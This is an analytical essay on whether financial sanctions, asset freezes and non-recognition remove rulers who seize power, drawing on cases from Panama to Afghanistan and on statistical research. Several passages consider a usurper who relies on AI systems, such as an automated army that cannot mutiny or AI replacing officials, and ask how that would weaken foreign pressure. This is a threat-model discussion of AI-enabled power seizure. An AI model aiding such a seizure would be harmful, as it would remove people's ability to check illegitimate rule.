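Eleven years later West African governments used the BCEAO again, this time against Mali. Colonel Assimi Goïta had led coups there in August 2020 and May 2021, and his government then proposed a transition that could have lasted until 2026. On 9 January 2022 ECOWAS and the currency union closed their borders with Mali, stopped most trade apart from necessities, and froze the state's accounts at the BCEAO.

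Mali's government kept paying its employees but had missed more than $300 million in debt payments by mid-2022. Much of that debt consisted of bonds sold on the regional market, so banks in the countries imposing the sanctions shared the loss. Mali could still export gold and trade through Guinea, whose own junta declined to close the border, and Mauritania, which does not belong to ECOWAS. In July 2022 ECOWAS lifted the economic sanctions in return for a promise to hand power to civilians by March 2024. Mali then cleared its arrears. The planned election never took place, and in July 2025 Goïta gave himself a renewable five-year term.

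Niger faced more pressure after General Tchiani's coup of 26 July 2023. ECOWAS froze the state's assets and suspended commercial and financial transactions with Niger. Nigeria cut off the electricity it sold to Niger, which was most of Niger's supply, and Western donors suspended aid. The junta cut the year's budget by 40% and, by early 2024, had missed more than $500 million in debt payments. ECOWAS also threatened to restore the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, by force if the junta did not yield within a week, but the threat lost credibility when the deadline passed and ECOWAS sent no troops.

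On 28 January 2024 the military governments of Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso announced that they were leaving ECOWAS. Four weeks later ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions on Niger, citing humanitarian reasons. The three countries formally left in January 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that the region's coup leaders have banded together to learn from one another. All three countries stayed in the currency union, so their leaders seem to have learned how much they depended on the shared currency.

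Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Niger are unusually easy to compare because they shared a currency and the same central bank, the BCEAO, froze all three governments' accounts. Only Gbagbo fell. One difference is that he had a rival inside the country with an army and a claim to the accounts, whereas Bazoum was a prisoner in his own residence. The BCEAO also went further in Côte d'Ivoire, where its threats led commercial banks to close. Banks in Mali and Niger kept operating, although cash ran short in Niger, so the juntas could still collect taxes and pay wages through them.

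### Haiti's generals profit from the embargo

Haitian officers overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide on 30 September 1991, eight months after his inauguration. The Organization of American States demanded his return within two days. On 4 October the United States froze the property of the Haitian government and central bank, then issued licences that let Aristide's exiled government spend some of it (Clinton 1993, *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Economic Sanctions Against Haiti*). Aristide therefore had an income abroad throughout his exile.

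The trade embargo was much leakier, as European governments could not agree to join it and tankers kept arriving. The Congressional Research Service's *Haiti* (1995), a chronology written for members of Congress, reports that the embargo had little effect on the regime and made life far worse for people who were already very poor. In June 1993 the UN Security Council made an oil, arms and financial embargo binding on every country, and the United States froze the personal assets of the regime's leaders and backers. Within days General Raoul Cédras, the head of the army, flew to New York to negotiate.

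On 3 July Cédras and Aristide signed the Governors Island agreement, which is the strongest evidence from Haiti that sanctions could change the junta's conduct. The fourth of its ten steps was to suspend the sanctions once parliament had confirmed a new prime minister, while Cédras's retirement and Aristide's return came eighth and ninth. The sanctions were suspended in late August, and the killings increased. On 11 October a crowd kept an American ship carrying military trainers from docking in Port-au-Prince while soldiers stood by, and Washington withdrew the ship. Three days later gunmen murdered Aristide's justice minister. Clinton (1993), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Haiti*, reported that the sanctions returned on 18 October, this time with six American warships to enforce them.

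By then the officers whom the embargo was meant to punish were profiting from it. They controlled the black market in fuel, taxed goods coming over the Dominican border, and took money from cocaine traffickers, according to Bartilow (2000), a political scientist who drew on declassified American intelligence reports. In June 1994 Cédras took 500,000 Haitian dollars to the central bank, which could not regularly pay government workers, and reportedly left with 500,000 American dollars, three times what he would have received at the market rate. The money was for a lobbying campaign in Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Haiti Military Plans to Lobby in U.S.* (1994).

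Haiti's business owners, who had welcomed the coup, did suffer. Employment in manufacturing fell from about 150,000 in the mid-1980s to about 10,000 by late 1993. Some owners told reporters they now accepted Aristide's return, but the military no longer depended on their contributions. Members of the elite said in The Moscow Times' *Sanctions Hurt Haiti But Not Rulers* that they could not have removed the generals even if they had wanted to.

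Bartilow nevertheless thinks that sanctions were essential to the outcome. He argues that the American ultimatum of September 1994 cannot by itself explain why the generals gave way without a fight, because the junta had ignored earlier threats of force. On his account, the black market paid for the growth of FRAPH, a paramilitary group allied with the police chief, to more than 10,000 members. FRAPH then threatened the army command's position, business owners lost their reason to support the regime, and a coalition that had held together for two years broke up.

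That may explain why nobody in Haiti was ready to fight for Cédras, but it explains less well why he left when he did. In October 1993 the junta had faced one ship, which turned around. In September 1994 it faced an invasion force authorised by the Security Council. On the evening it learned that American aircraft were on their way, it signed an agreement to step down. Bartilow himself regards the threat of force as necessary. Cédras flew to Panama on 13 October, two days before Aristide returned. The United States released the leaders' frozen assets, reportedly worth millions of dollars, so the freeze was useful at the end as something to trade for their departure.

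### Myanmar and Afghanistan lose their reserves

Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021. Three days later, someone acting for the new authorities tried to move about $1 billion that the central bank held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Bank officials delayed the transfer, and on 10 February President Biden issued an order that gave them firm legal grounds to block it. If the army had moved the money a week before the coup, the transfer would probably have gone through.

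The loss hurt the generals but did not stop them from paying their soldiers, because Myanmar has its own currency, the kyat. They borrowed from the central bank, which in effect created the money, and forced exporters to hand over foreign earnings at a poor exchange rate. The kyat traded at about 1,330 to the dollar before the coup and at more than 4,000 on the informal market by 2024. Everyone who held kyat paid for the army through higher prices. The regime still depended partly on foreign suppliers. A German company that had supplied materials for banknotes stopped deliveries in March 2021, but the regime kept issuing notes and added a 20,000-kyat note in 2023.

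The most serious danger to Myanmar's junta came from armed opponents. An offensive by ethnic armies that began in October 2023 took large parts of the borderlands, including an army regional headquarters at Lashio. China, which wanted stability and trade on its border, then pressed the rebels to stop and helped the junta recover the town in 2025. China's support therefore mattered more to the junta than the funds it was denied in New York.

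The dispute over recognition has moved more slowly. Many governments dealt with Myanmar's generals in practice, although the overthrown government's envoy kept the UN seat. The army held elections in three stages between 28 December 2025 and 25 January 2026. It had dissolved the main opposition party, and there was no voting in much of the territory it did not control. The army's own party won, and in the spring parliament made the coup leader, Min Aung Hlaing, president. Russia and China had supported the vote, but the regional bloc, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, had declined to endorse it. Rulers hold elections of this kind partly to give foreign governments that want to resume normal dealings a reason to do so.

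When the Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, Afghanistan's central bank had about $7 billion at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which the United States froze at once. Foreign aid, which had paid for roughly three-quarters of public spending, stopped at about the same time. Banks closed, then reopened with tight limits on withdrawals, and many teachers and health workers went unpaid for months. Output fell by about a fifth in 2021. The new rulers could not simply print afghanis to cover the shortfall, because companies in Europe printed the notes and more than half of bank deposits were in foreign currency.

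In February 2022 Biden divided the $7 billion in Afghan central bank reserves held in New York. Half remained there while families of people killed in the attacks of 11 September 2001 sought it as compensation. A federal judge ruled against them in February 2023, partly because using the central bank's money to pay the Taliban's debts would have implied that the Taliban were Afghanistan's government. The other $3.5 billion went to a private trust, the Fund for the Afghan People, which is based in Geneva and keeps its money at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. By 2025 the fund held nearly $4 billion and had spent none of it on helping Afghans.

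The Taliban stayed in power without foreign recognition or access to Afghanistan's frozen reserves. They had fought for twenty years on little money, and they collected customs duties more effectively than the government they had overthrown. The United Nations also flew in dollars for its own relief work, about $1.8 billion in 2022, which steadied the currency. Non-recognition did not isolate them for long. China accepted a Taliban ambassador in January 2024, and on 3 July 2025 Russia became the first state to recognise their government, though they had made no concession on girls' education, one of the main demands of Western governments. The reserves probably matter more to the Afghan economy than to the country's rulers, which limits the leverage anyone gains by withholding them.

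### Money and force

| Case | What outsiders withheld | How it reached the ruler | How long the ruler lasted | What ended the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panama, 1988–89 | Recognition, deposits in the US, payments by American firms and the canal | No dollars for wages, banks shut for nine weeks, a failed coup | Nearly 22 months | American invasion |
| Haiti, 1991–94 | Recognition, state funds in the US, aid, trade, oil | Business owners turned away; officers profited from smuggling | Three years | A deal to leave, with an invasion under way |
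| Côte d'Ivoire, 2010–11 | Recognition, the account at the regional central bank, cocoa sales | Banks shut for ten weeks, salaries late | Three and a half months after the cut-off | Rival's army, with French and UN air attacks |
| Mali, 2022 | The account at the regional central bank, most regional trade | Missed debt payments | Outlasted six months of sanctions | A promise of elections, later broken |
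| Niger, 2023–24 | The account at the regional central bank, trade, electricity, aid | Missed debt payments, a 40% budget cut | Outlasted seven months of sanctions | ECOWAS relented |
| Myanmar, since 2021 | About $1 billion in New York, the UN seat, some banking | Scarce dollars, a falling currency | More than five years | No settlement; army-run elections |
| Afghanistan, since 2021 | About $7 billion in the US, aid, recognition by nearly all states | Bank limits, unpaid public workers, a deep recession | More than five years | No settlement; Russian recognition |

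Noriega in Panama, Cédras in Haiti and Gbagbo in Côte d'Ivoire lost power when foreign troops attacked or were about to. The rulers of Mali, Niger, Myanmar and Afghanistan faced no foreign invasion, and they have either outlasted the diplomatic and financial pressure or are still under it. In these cases, military force, rather than financial pressure, was decisive.

The financial measures may still have mattered. The same governments imposed them first and used force later, because a president who has spent two years trying to remove a dictator without force is under pressure to use it when that fails. Sanctions may also make the fighting easier. Haitian soldiers did not resist, and many Ivorian soldiers went home. In Panama, where the army had been paid, hundreds of people died in the invasion. But Panama was also the only one of the three where American troops launched a full assault,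 so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of pay.

Whether foreign governments used force also depended on the target. Panama and Haiti were small, close to the United States and militarily weak, and French troops were already stationed in Abidjan. Nobody seriously considered invading Myanmar, which borders China, and the United States had just left Afghanistan after losing a war there. A ruler who seized power in a country with nuclear weapons or a capable automated army would be in a position more like that of the rulers of Myanmar and Afghanistan. Foreign governments could not use the threat of invasion that finally removed Cédras, and none of these cases shows financial pressure succeeding in its place.

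### Dependence on somebody else's money

Denying recognition and funds took effect fastest where the ruler could not issue the currency. Panama's banks closed within a week of Delvalle's removal, and public wages stopped soon after. Côte d'Ivoire's banks took about seven weeks to close, or three from the resignation of the BCEAO's governor. Haiti and Myanmar had their own currencies, so their governments could keep paying people, though the money bought less each year.

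Mali and Niger show that using a foreign currency does not lead to a quick collapse unless the issuer also cuts off the commercial banks, which harms everyone in the country and may ruin lenders in neighbouring ones. Afghanistan shows that a country with its own currency can be nearly as exposed if its savings are in dollars and donors fund its budget. Exposure seems to depend on whether the ruler needs a regular supply of cash that foreigners control. Freezing reserves held for emergencies works much more slowly.

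Noriega lost cash more suddenly than any other ruler in this group, but he stayed in power for another 21 months. He had few bills that he absolutely had to pay, and he paid his soldiers first. A ruler who had replaced most soldiers and officials with AI systems could have even fewer essential bills.

The method the BCEAO used against Gbagbo could not work against someone who took over the United States or China, because that person would control the country's own currency. It could work in a euro country, because no member government can create euros by itself. When the European Central Bank stopped increasing its emergency support for Greek banks in June 2015, Greece closed them for three weeks. Greece had an elected government and the dispute was about debt, but the central bank would have the same power over a usurper if the other members agreed to use it.

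### The coups that leave no case history

The best-documented cases, including these, are mostly ones in which early pressure failed, because sanctions accumulate, officials write reports and reporters visit only when a ruler refuses to give in. The Council on Foreign Relations' list of failed or reversed seizures includes two that ended before anyone could freeze a central bank's reserves. In Peru in 2022, police arrested President Pedro Castillo within hours of his attempt to dissolve Congress. In Benin in December 2025, loyal troops defeated mutinous soldiers in a day with help from Nigerian aircraft.

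Economic pressure may have worked in some short episodes. President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala dissolved Congress and the Supreme Court in May 1993. The United States suspended aid and threatened the country's trade privileges, exporters became alarmed, and the army withdrew its support within about a week. Guatemalan judges and protesters also resisted him, so it is again uncertain how much the economic pressure contributed. A set of cases that included Serrano but not Noriega would make trade threats look very powerful.

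These case histories leave out any plotters who were deterred by what happened to Noriega or Gbagbo, which makes foreign pressure look weaker than it is. They also leave out coups that other governments quickly accepted, which makes it look stronger. For example, when Egypt's generals removed an elected president in 2013, the United States avoided its own rule against aid after a coup by not calling the removal a coup.

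## Cross-country statistics on whether foreign pressure shortens a regime's life

A data set covering most countries over several decades includes rulers who fell within a week and rulers whom nobody punished, so it avoids some of the bias of relying on famous cases such as Noriega's. Researchers first used such data to count how often sanctions worked. Later they also compared how long rulers last with and without sanctions, which is a better test of whether foreign pressure endangers someone who has seized power.

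### Counting successes

The best-known count of how often sanctions work comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, who collected cases going back to 1914. By 1990 they had 115 cases and judged that sanctions had worked in 40 of them, about a third. According to the course notes *Sanctions Effectiveness*, the success rate was 36% in the first edition of their book, in 1985, and 34% in later ones. The third edition, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and colleagues, 2007), bases its statistics on 174 case studies.

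They scored each case from one to four on how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores and counted nine or more as a success. *Sanctions Effectiveness, Development and Regime Type* (Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti, 2026) repeats a common objection that a large contribution to a mediocre result gets the same combined score as a small contribution to a good one. This distorts average combined scores more than the success rate, because a product of nine requires at least a three on both scales. But a three is a fairly low bar, since sanctions can earn it by making a substantial contribution alongside an invasion or a civil war.

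In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes and accepted five, which cut the success rate to about 4%. According to Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, he found that direct or indirect force settled 18 of the cases and that in eight the target never made the concessions demanded. Six were trade disputes, which he did not regard as sanctions, and he thought the other three were impossible to judge.

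Pape asked whether sanctions can achieve a political aim without force, while Hufbauer's team asked whether they helped achieve it. Hufbauer later wrote in an essay for Cato Unbound that success "is in the eye of the beholder". Pape counts sanctions as a success only if the target conceded most of what was demanded after they were threatened or imposed, and no more credible explanation exists for the change. He defended this test against Elliott in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Foreign troops were involved in the fall of Noriega, Cédras and Gbagbo, so sanctions would get no credit under Pape's test but could get some under Hufbauer's.

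The success rate also depends on the sanctions' purpose. Djankov and Su (2024) find that sanctions meant to prevent or end wars, or aimed at terrorism, have a significant deterrent effect. Sanctions over human rights or democratic stability, or intended to destabilise a regime, tend to fail. Pressure on a usurper falls into this second group, so it probably succeeds less often than the average rate of a third.

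More basically, success counts leave out countries that nobody sanctioned, so they can't show how many of the governments that gave way would have done so anyway. The counts also measure concessions, not whether the ruler fell.

### What a higher hazard means for a ruler

Political scientists use a method from medicine to study how long rulers last. For each year, they estimate the hazard, which is the chance that a ruler still in office will lose power in the coming year. They then test whether the hazard is higher under sanctions, after accounting for other things that bring rulers down, such as poverty and civil war.

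A percentage increase in a hazard is easy to misread. Suppose a ruler has a 10% chance of falling each year and sanctions raise this hazard by 28%. The new hazard is 12.8% (10% × 1.28), which lowers the ruler's chance of lasting five years from about 59% (0.9⁵) to about 50% (0.872⁵).

Out of 100 such rulers, then, 41 would lose power within five years without sanctions and 50 would with them. Nine more would be a respectable result for a policy that kills none of the sanctioning country's soldiers. But about four-fifths of the sanctioned rulers who fell would have fallen in that time anyway. No single case history, however well documented, could reveal an effect of this size.

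The same increase matters much less to a ruler who was secure to begin with:

| Yearly hazard without sanctions | Yearly hazard with sanctions | Chance of lasting five years without sanctions | Chance of lasting five years with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38.4% | 17% | 9% |
| 10% | 12.8% | 59% | 50% |
| 2% | 2.6% | 90% | 88% |

A ruler whose army could not mutiny would presumably start near the bottom of this table. The arithmetic assumes, as the usual survival models do, that sanctions multiply a ruler's existing risk of losing power. If they instead added the same 2.8 percentage points to every ruler's annual risk, the secure ruler's chance of lasting five years would fall from 90% to 78%. Sanctions could plausibly work this way if they cut off a bottleneck input.

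### Which rulers face sanctions

Marinov (2005), in *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, compared leaders in many countries over time and found that economic pressure destabilises them. He also argued that pressure can change policy only if it destabilises the leader, because a leader who runs no extra risk of losing office has little reason to give in. He therefore took his result as a sign that sanctions are more useful than pessimists believed, even in cases where the leader survived.

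Marinov's sample included elected leaders, though. Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti note that he found slightly more instability in democracies than in autocracies. A usurper can cancel the kind of election that a prime minister might lose after a recession.

Comparisons of this kind also have a selection problem, because governments do not impose sanctions at random and may prefer targets that already look shaky. *Sanctions and Leaders*, an explainer from Game Theory 101, gives one reason to expect this: sanctions are effective partly because they can drive a leader out, and outsiders know least about a new leader's hold on power. A government is therefore more likely to overestimate what sanctions will do to a new leader, especially in an autocracy, and to impose them. New leaders include anyone who has just seized power. If new leaders fall more often than established ones, as one would expect,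 a simple comparison will show sanctioned leaders falling more often even if the sanctions did nothing.

The statistical study *Political Relations, Leader Stability, and Economic Coercion* starts from the premise that a sanctioning government gains if an adversary falls and loses if a friend does. The government is therefore more willing to put pressure on a friendly ruler when that ruler is secure enough to survive. This also distorts the statistics, making sanctions look weaker than they are against friends and stronger than they are against unstable adversaries.

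Threats of sanctions also distort the data. A ruler who gives in to a threat never appears as sanctioned, so the rulers who do appear are disproportionately stubborn or well protected. Data on imposed sanctions alone also omit what the threats achieved.

Licht (2015), in *Hazards or Hassles*, tried to correct for these problems. She allowed for the possibility that leaders who face threats or sanctions were already at greater or lesser risk, and she used better records of when leaders lost office. The estimated effect became considerably smaller, and she concluded that sanctions "rarely destabilize their targets". I expect her estimate is closer to the truth than the earlier ones, because the choice of targets is the most obvious source of error in a study like this, but statistical corrections can't fully replace a fair comparison group.

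### Coups in sanctioned countries

Sanctions might also endanger a ruler by encouraging other officers to attempt a coup. Langer (2024) tested this in *Western Sanctions and Coups d'État*, using data on 156 countries between 1972 and 2013. The data contain 5,219 country-years (one country in one year), of which 1,057 had sanctions in force. There were 183 coups, including failed attempts, and 86 succeeded. Langer estimated whether sanctions by the United States or European Union countries in one year made a coup more likely in the next, allowing for differences between regions and between years.

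In the simplest version, Western sanctions raised the yearly chance of a coup by 2 percentage points, a big increase given that the average across the data is only about 3.5%. When Langer added measures of democracy, human rights and armed conflict, the increase shrank to 0.4 points and was not statistically significant. For successful coups, it was 1.1 points and only weakly significant. Langer argues that the true effect lies between the two versions. Leaving out repression and civil war exaggerates the effect, because they lead other states to impose sanctions, but including them may hide some of it.

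The results are stronger after the Cold War. From 1992 onwards, sanctions raised the chance of a coup by 1.7 percentage points and of a successful one by 2.1 points, even with the political measures included. Before then, they had no detectable effect. Langer also found that the added risk is greatest at the start, at 4.2 points, and falls by about 0.7 points a year, so it would reach zero in six years. This fits the Council on Foreign Relations' advice to act before a coup leader consolidates power.

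There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. Sanctions can raise the chance of a successful coup by more than the chance of an attempt only if failed attempts become rarer, since every successful coup is also an attempt. More likely, the two figures differ because they come from different samples. Langer also compared countries within the same region instead of comparing each country with its own past, so chronically unstable countries that attract both coups and sanctions could produce much of the pattern.

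Coups also provoke sanctions, and one coup often follows another, so a second coup can look like an effect of the sanctions imposed after the first. Langer lagged the sanctions by a year, controlled for recent coups, and found no unusual number of coups in the period before sanctions. But that last check appears to leave out the year the sanctions began, when a coup that provoked them would usually have happened.

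Karabulut similarly found that, from 1990 to 2015, sanctions intended to promote democracy made leaders more likely to lose power irregularly, for instance in a coup, while economic growth made this less likely. If very capable AI produced fast growth, that growth might protect a usurper, apart from anything the AI did for the army.

Even if sanctions encourage coups, the officers who seize power in one may have no more right to govern than the ruler they replaced. And sanctions could not encourage a mutiny in an army of AI systems that obeyed only the ruler.

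### Foreign reactions to a successful coup

Some researchers look only at leaders who came to power in coups, which excludes elected prime ministers. Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018), in *Even Generals Need Friends*, used records of political events to classify how people at home and governments abroad reacted to each coup, and measured how long the new leader stayed in power. They expected hostile reactions to shorten a leader's time in office, and found that international responses strongly affected how long leaders lasted, especially responses from strong states and organisations. They also found tentative evidence that the reactions of individual states mattered most during the Cold War and those of international organisations afterwards.

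This result is more encouraging for advocates of foreign pressure than Licht's, but both can be true. A leader who took over last week has not yet sorted out who is loyal, and officers who are still deciding whom to back may watch closely what Washington or the African Union does. Licht's sample included many leaders who had been in office for years. But selection could also explain some of the result, because foreign governments can see which coups are going badly, and it is easier for them to condemn a general who seems likely to be gone by the end of the month than one they will have to deal with for a decade.

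Foreign condemnation may also make coup leaders who stay in power more repressive. Thyne and Hitch (2020), in *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, argue that a coup leader supported by foreign democracies has a reason to hold elections, to keep that support and gain legitimacy at home. A leader they condemn has no such support to protect and tends to turn to authoritarian rule to survive. They found that international reactions affect how democratic a country becomes after a coup. Foreign governments may therefore face a difficult choice, because the reaction most likely to remove a coup leader quickly could also make the regime more repressive if the leader stays. AI could worsen that choice by making repression easier.

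Dictators who had strong foreign backing provide another test of how much it matters. *The Durability of Client Regimes* (Casey 2020) covers every autocracy that a great power sponsored between 1946 and 2010. Sponsorship by the United States, Britain or France made no difference to how long these regimes survived. But Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of collapse, and Casey argues that this was because Moscow helped its clients prevent military coups and the Western powers did not.

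If Western support did little to keep dictators in power, withdrawing it may do little to remove them. This inference is uncertain because Western governments may have spent most on the dictators who were in most trouble. Still, protection against their own armies seems to have helped these rulers more than general support from a rich ally. A ruler with a reliable automated army would not need a foreign sponsor for that protection.

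### Whether the prospect of sanctions deters plotters

None of these studies tests whether the prospect of sanctions deters coups. The Council on Foreign Relations links restrictions on coup governments to periods with fewer coups, but this link is hard to confirm because much else was changing when regional organisations adopted their bans. When African governments agreed in 2000 to reject unconstitutional changes of government, the Cold War had been over for less than a decade and superpowers were no longer arming rival factions across the continent. From 2020, soldiers took power in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon although the ban was still in place. Plotters may have stopped believing that anyone would enforce it, or it may never have deterred them.

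Langer sets out a simple model of the plotter's decision that helps to show whom a ban could deter. Let *p* be the chance that the coup succeeds, *B* the value of success to the plotters and *C* the value of failure, which is normally negative. They go ahead if

*p* × *B* + (1 − *p*) × *C*

is greater than the value of leaving things as they are. Sanctions on coup governments reduce *B*. They leave *C* alone, since a plotter who fails will go to prison or worse whatever foreign governments do.

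If success is worth 100 to the plotters, failure −100 and doing nothing zero, they will attempt a coup when they think it has a better than even chance. If they expect sanctions to cut the value of success by a fifth, to 80, they need a chance of about 56%. The threat therefore deters only plotters who put their chances between 50% and 56%. That could still be a fair number, because 47% of the coups in Langer's data succeeded, which suggests that many plotters face roughly even odds.

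If AI gives a plotter a 90% chance of success, sanctions would have to reduce the value of the prize from 100 to about 11 to deter that plotter. Few of the penalties in the historical cases came close to that, at least for the ruler personally. Measures that make a coup less likely to succeed, such as preventing any one person from secretly controlling military AI systems, would probably be a stronger deterrent than a threat to withhold recognition.

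### Rulers who depend on paid supporters

Sanctions may affect some kinds of regime much more than others, which an average effect would not show. Political scientists often follow Barbara Geddes in sorting dictatorships by who controls access to office. In a military regime, a group of officers decides who will rule. In a single-party regime, the party controls access to office, and in a personalist regime, one leader does.

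Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright (2010) used this classification to study authoritarian rulers from 1960 to 1997. They found that sanctions made personalist rulers more likely to lose power but had little effect in single-party and military regimes. Their explanation, as Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti summarise it, is that personalist rulers rely on revenue from abroad to reward their supporters, while single-party and military regimes can raise more in taxes and move spending towards repression and rewards for loyalists. Escribà-Folch and Wright later added that oil revenue makes dictators of every kind resilient.

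Langer's results loosely fit this pattern. Excluding personalist regimes lowers the estimated effect of sanctions on coups after 1991 from 1.7 to 1.0 points, and the effect is no longer statistically significant. But it also loses significance when single-party regimes are excluded, at 1.5 points, and the data include too few coups for either change to be strong evidence.

Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti tested the idea on 309 episodes of sanctions between 1990 and 2018, including suspensions of foreign aid, which many other data sets leave out. They measured whether the target conceded at least part of what was demanded, not whether the ruler fell. In the 233 episodes with the necessary data, single-party regimes were about 29 percentage points less likely to make a concession, and military regimes about 23 points less likely. Personalist regimes were 4 points less likely, a difference that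 could easily have been chance. Parties and armies therefore seem to make a government more resistant to sanctions, an advantage that a personalist ruler lacks.

The finding about military regimes depends on the classification used. It disappeared when the two researchers used one that counts 106 of the episodes as involving military regimes. Geddes and her colleagues count only 47, even including mixed types. The finding about single-party regimes has more support, since the earlier studies also found them to be among the most resilient.

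Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti use Malawi to show how a personalist regime can collapse. Hastings Banda had ruled since independence in 1964, and kept ministers and members of parliament loyal by helping them into the profitable tobacco and sugar businesses. In March 1992 the country's Catholic bishops called for greater freedom, and protests spread. Donors suspended most aid within two months. The currency lost 22% of its value, the economy shrank by more than 7%, and Banda tried and failed to get replacement money from China and North Korea. In October he announced a referendum on whether to allow other parties. In the vote, 63% were in favor, and Banda lost the presidential election of May 1994.

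No foreign troops were involved in Malawi, so it may be better evidence than Panama or Haiti that financial pressure works. But a severe drought in southern Africa in 1992 caused part of the economic collapse, and the protests had started before the donors acted. Banda also depended on aid, which is harder to replace than trade. A country under a trade embargo can usually find another state that wants to profit from trading with it, but few governments will give money to replace a departing donor.

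The statistics reflect that difference. Each additional $10,000 of national income per person was associated with a fall of 11 to 15 points in the chance that sanctions in general would produce a concession. Income gave no such protection against aid suspensions on their own. A second paper, *Aid Sanctions and Hybrid Regimes* (Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti, 2026), used a data set of the same size and period. It found that aid suspensions were at least as effective as economic sanctions against hybrid regimes, which combine features of democracy and dictatorship. Hybrid regimes were more vulnerable than full dictatorships, and vulnerability tended to rise with political openness. An elected president partway through dismantling a democracy may therefore be easier to influence than one who has finished.

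Little of this applies directly to a country that leads in AI, which would be rich and would receive no aid. Fiji is a target in 12 of the 309 episodes and China in two. The United States is never a target, although it imposed sanctions in 91 episodes, more than anyone else. Extending the estimated effect of income to a country as rich as the United States would give a negative probability of concession, which shows how far outside the data such a country lies. If the coup took place in the United States, the coalition imposing sanctions would also lack the government with the most experience of doing so.

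The personalist result is still useful because of its explanation. A ruler who used AI to take sole control of a state would look like an extreme personalist, with no party or officer corps to share power with, and researchers would probably code the regime as personalist. But sanctions would not necessarily work unusually well against it. Personalist rulers are vulnerable because they must keep buying loyalty, and AI could remove most of that expense. AI could also collect taxes and police the population, abilities that seem to protect single-party regimes.

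Such a ruler might be unusually vulnerable before automation was complete, because the regime would still depend on a small circle of engineers, commanders and security staff, with no party organisation to hold them together. Paying a small group costs little, so a shortage of money would not necessarily turn its members against the ruler. But each would be hard to replace, and a few defections could do more damage than thousands of unpaid civil servants did in Panama.

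## Surveys and experiments on how people inside a sanctioned country respond

Foreign pressure can bring down a ruler through the public only if people blame the ruler for their hardship and act on it. They may instead blame the foreigners and support the ruler, a reaction political scientists call a rally round the flag. John Mueller described it in 1970 in a study of American presidents' approval ratings during international crises.

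It is hard to measure how much sanctions rally people behind a ruler, because governments usually impose them just after the ruler has done something that may itself be popular. Vladimir Putin's approval rating rose from 65% in February 2014 to 80% in April, according to the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster. Western governments imposed their first sanctions in March, but Russia also annexed Crimea that month, which most Russians welcomed.

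### Sanctions or Crimea

*Do Economic Sanctions Cause a Rally Around the Flag?* (Frye 2017) used survey experiments to test whether sanctions increase support for a country's leaders. In November 2016, interviewers asked 2,000 Russians how much they supported their country's leadership, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some respondents, chosen at random, were first reminded that the United States had imposed sanctions since 2014, and others heard the same about the European Union. Average support was 3.52 with no reminder, 3.40 after the American one and 3.46 after the European one.

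Frye repeated the experiment with 1,600 people in January 2017. This time the American reminder raised support from 3.59 to 3.71, a difference that could easily be chance. When the reminder added that the sanctions were a response to the annexation of Crimea, support rose to 3.95, an increase of about a tenth of the scale's full range. Frye concluded that Russians were rallying around the annexation and that the sanctions themselves had little effect. Respondents did notice the reminder, since it lowered their rating of the United States from 2.10 to 1.92 in the first survey. The later journal article, *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion*, reports that some groups withdrew support from their government when they heard about sanctions.

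Reminding people of sanctions is a weak substitute for imposing them, though, because every respondent had already lived under the sanctions for more than two years. If the sanctions had caused a rally in 2014, support would also have risen in the group that heard no reminder, and the experiment would have missed the rally.

Gold, Hinz and Valsecchi (2024), in *To Russia with Love?*, found that sanctions rallied voters behind Putin. They used a model of world trade to estimate what each of 75 Russian regions would have exported without the sanctions, and used the shortfall to measure the region's exposure. Then they compared election results in about 2,300 districts before and after 2014. For each additional 2.9% of exports that a region lost (one standard deviation), Putin and his party gained about 1.4 percentage points of the vote. Most of this gain came at the expense of Communist parties,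 whose campaigns dwell on Soviet greatness and Western hostility. Liberal parties neither gained nor lost.

The regions that later lost the most trade had not been moving towards Putin before 2014, which supports the result. But the annexation of Crimea could still explain the pattern if people in those regions reacted to it more strongly, a difference that would not appear in earlier election results. Gold and colleagues did check regions with close trading ties to Ukraine and found that the effect was, if anything, weaker there.

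*Did Sanctions Help Putin?* (2019) also found a rally. Between 2012 and 2018, Putin's vote rose more at polling stations close to a sanctioned firm than at others.

These results can be reconciled, because a survey of 2,000 people divided into several groups could easily miss a shift of one or two voters in a hundred. Neither the experiments nor the election results suggest that the sanctions of 2014 turned many Russians against Putin.

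### When hardship reaches households

Sanctions on Russia became much heavier after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In January 2026 pollsters interviewed 1,617 Russians in their homes for the Levada Center's *Perception of Western sanctions against Russia* (2026). 73% wanted Russia to carry on regardless of the sanctions, and 18% wanted it to make concessions to get them lifted. But 87% said that sanctions had caused no serious problems for them or their families, so the survey is weak evidence of how Russians would react to severe hardship.

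Among people whom sanctions had hurt, 34% favored concessions, but hardship may not have changed their minds. People who already disliked Putin may have been readier to notice the damage or mention it. Of those who disapproved of him, 26% reported serious problems, compared with 11% of everyone.

Russian opinion is shifting slowly. The share of Russians who believe sanctions will strengthen their country fell from 62% in May 2024 to 53%, and the share who see significant damage rose from 9% to 19%. In the mid-2026 CSIS commentary *Russian Attitudes Are Shifting as the War's Effects Come Home*, Maria Snegovaya and Jade McGlynn argue that economic decline erodes support for the war more than military setbacks do. They attribute this mainly to "loyalists", the 35 to 40% of Russians who back the Kremlin without much ideology and mostly want to be left alone. The share of Russians who said their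 finances had worsened doubled to 41% between January 2024 and March 2026. Putin's approval fell from 87% in August 2025 to a still high 79% the following April.

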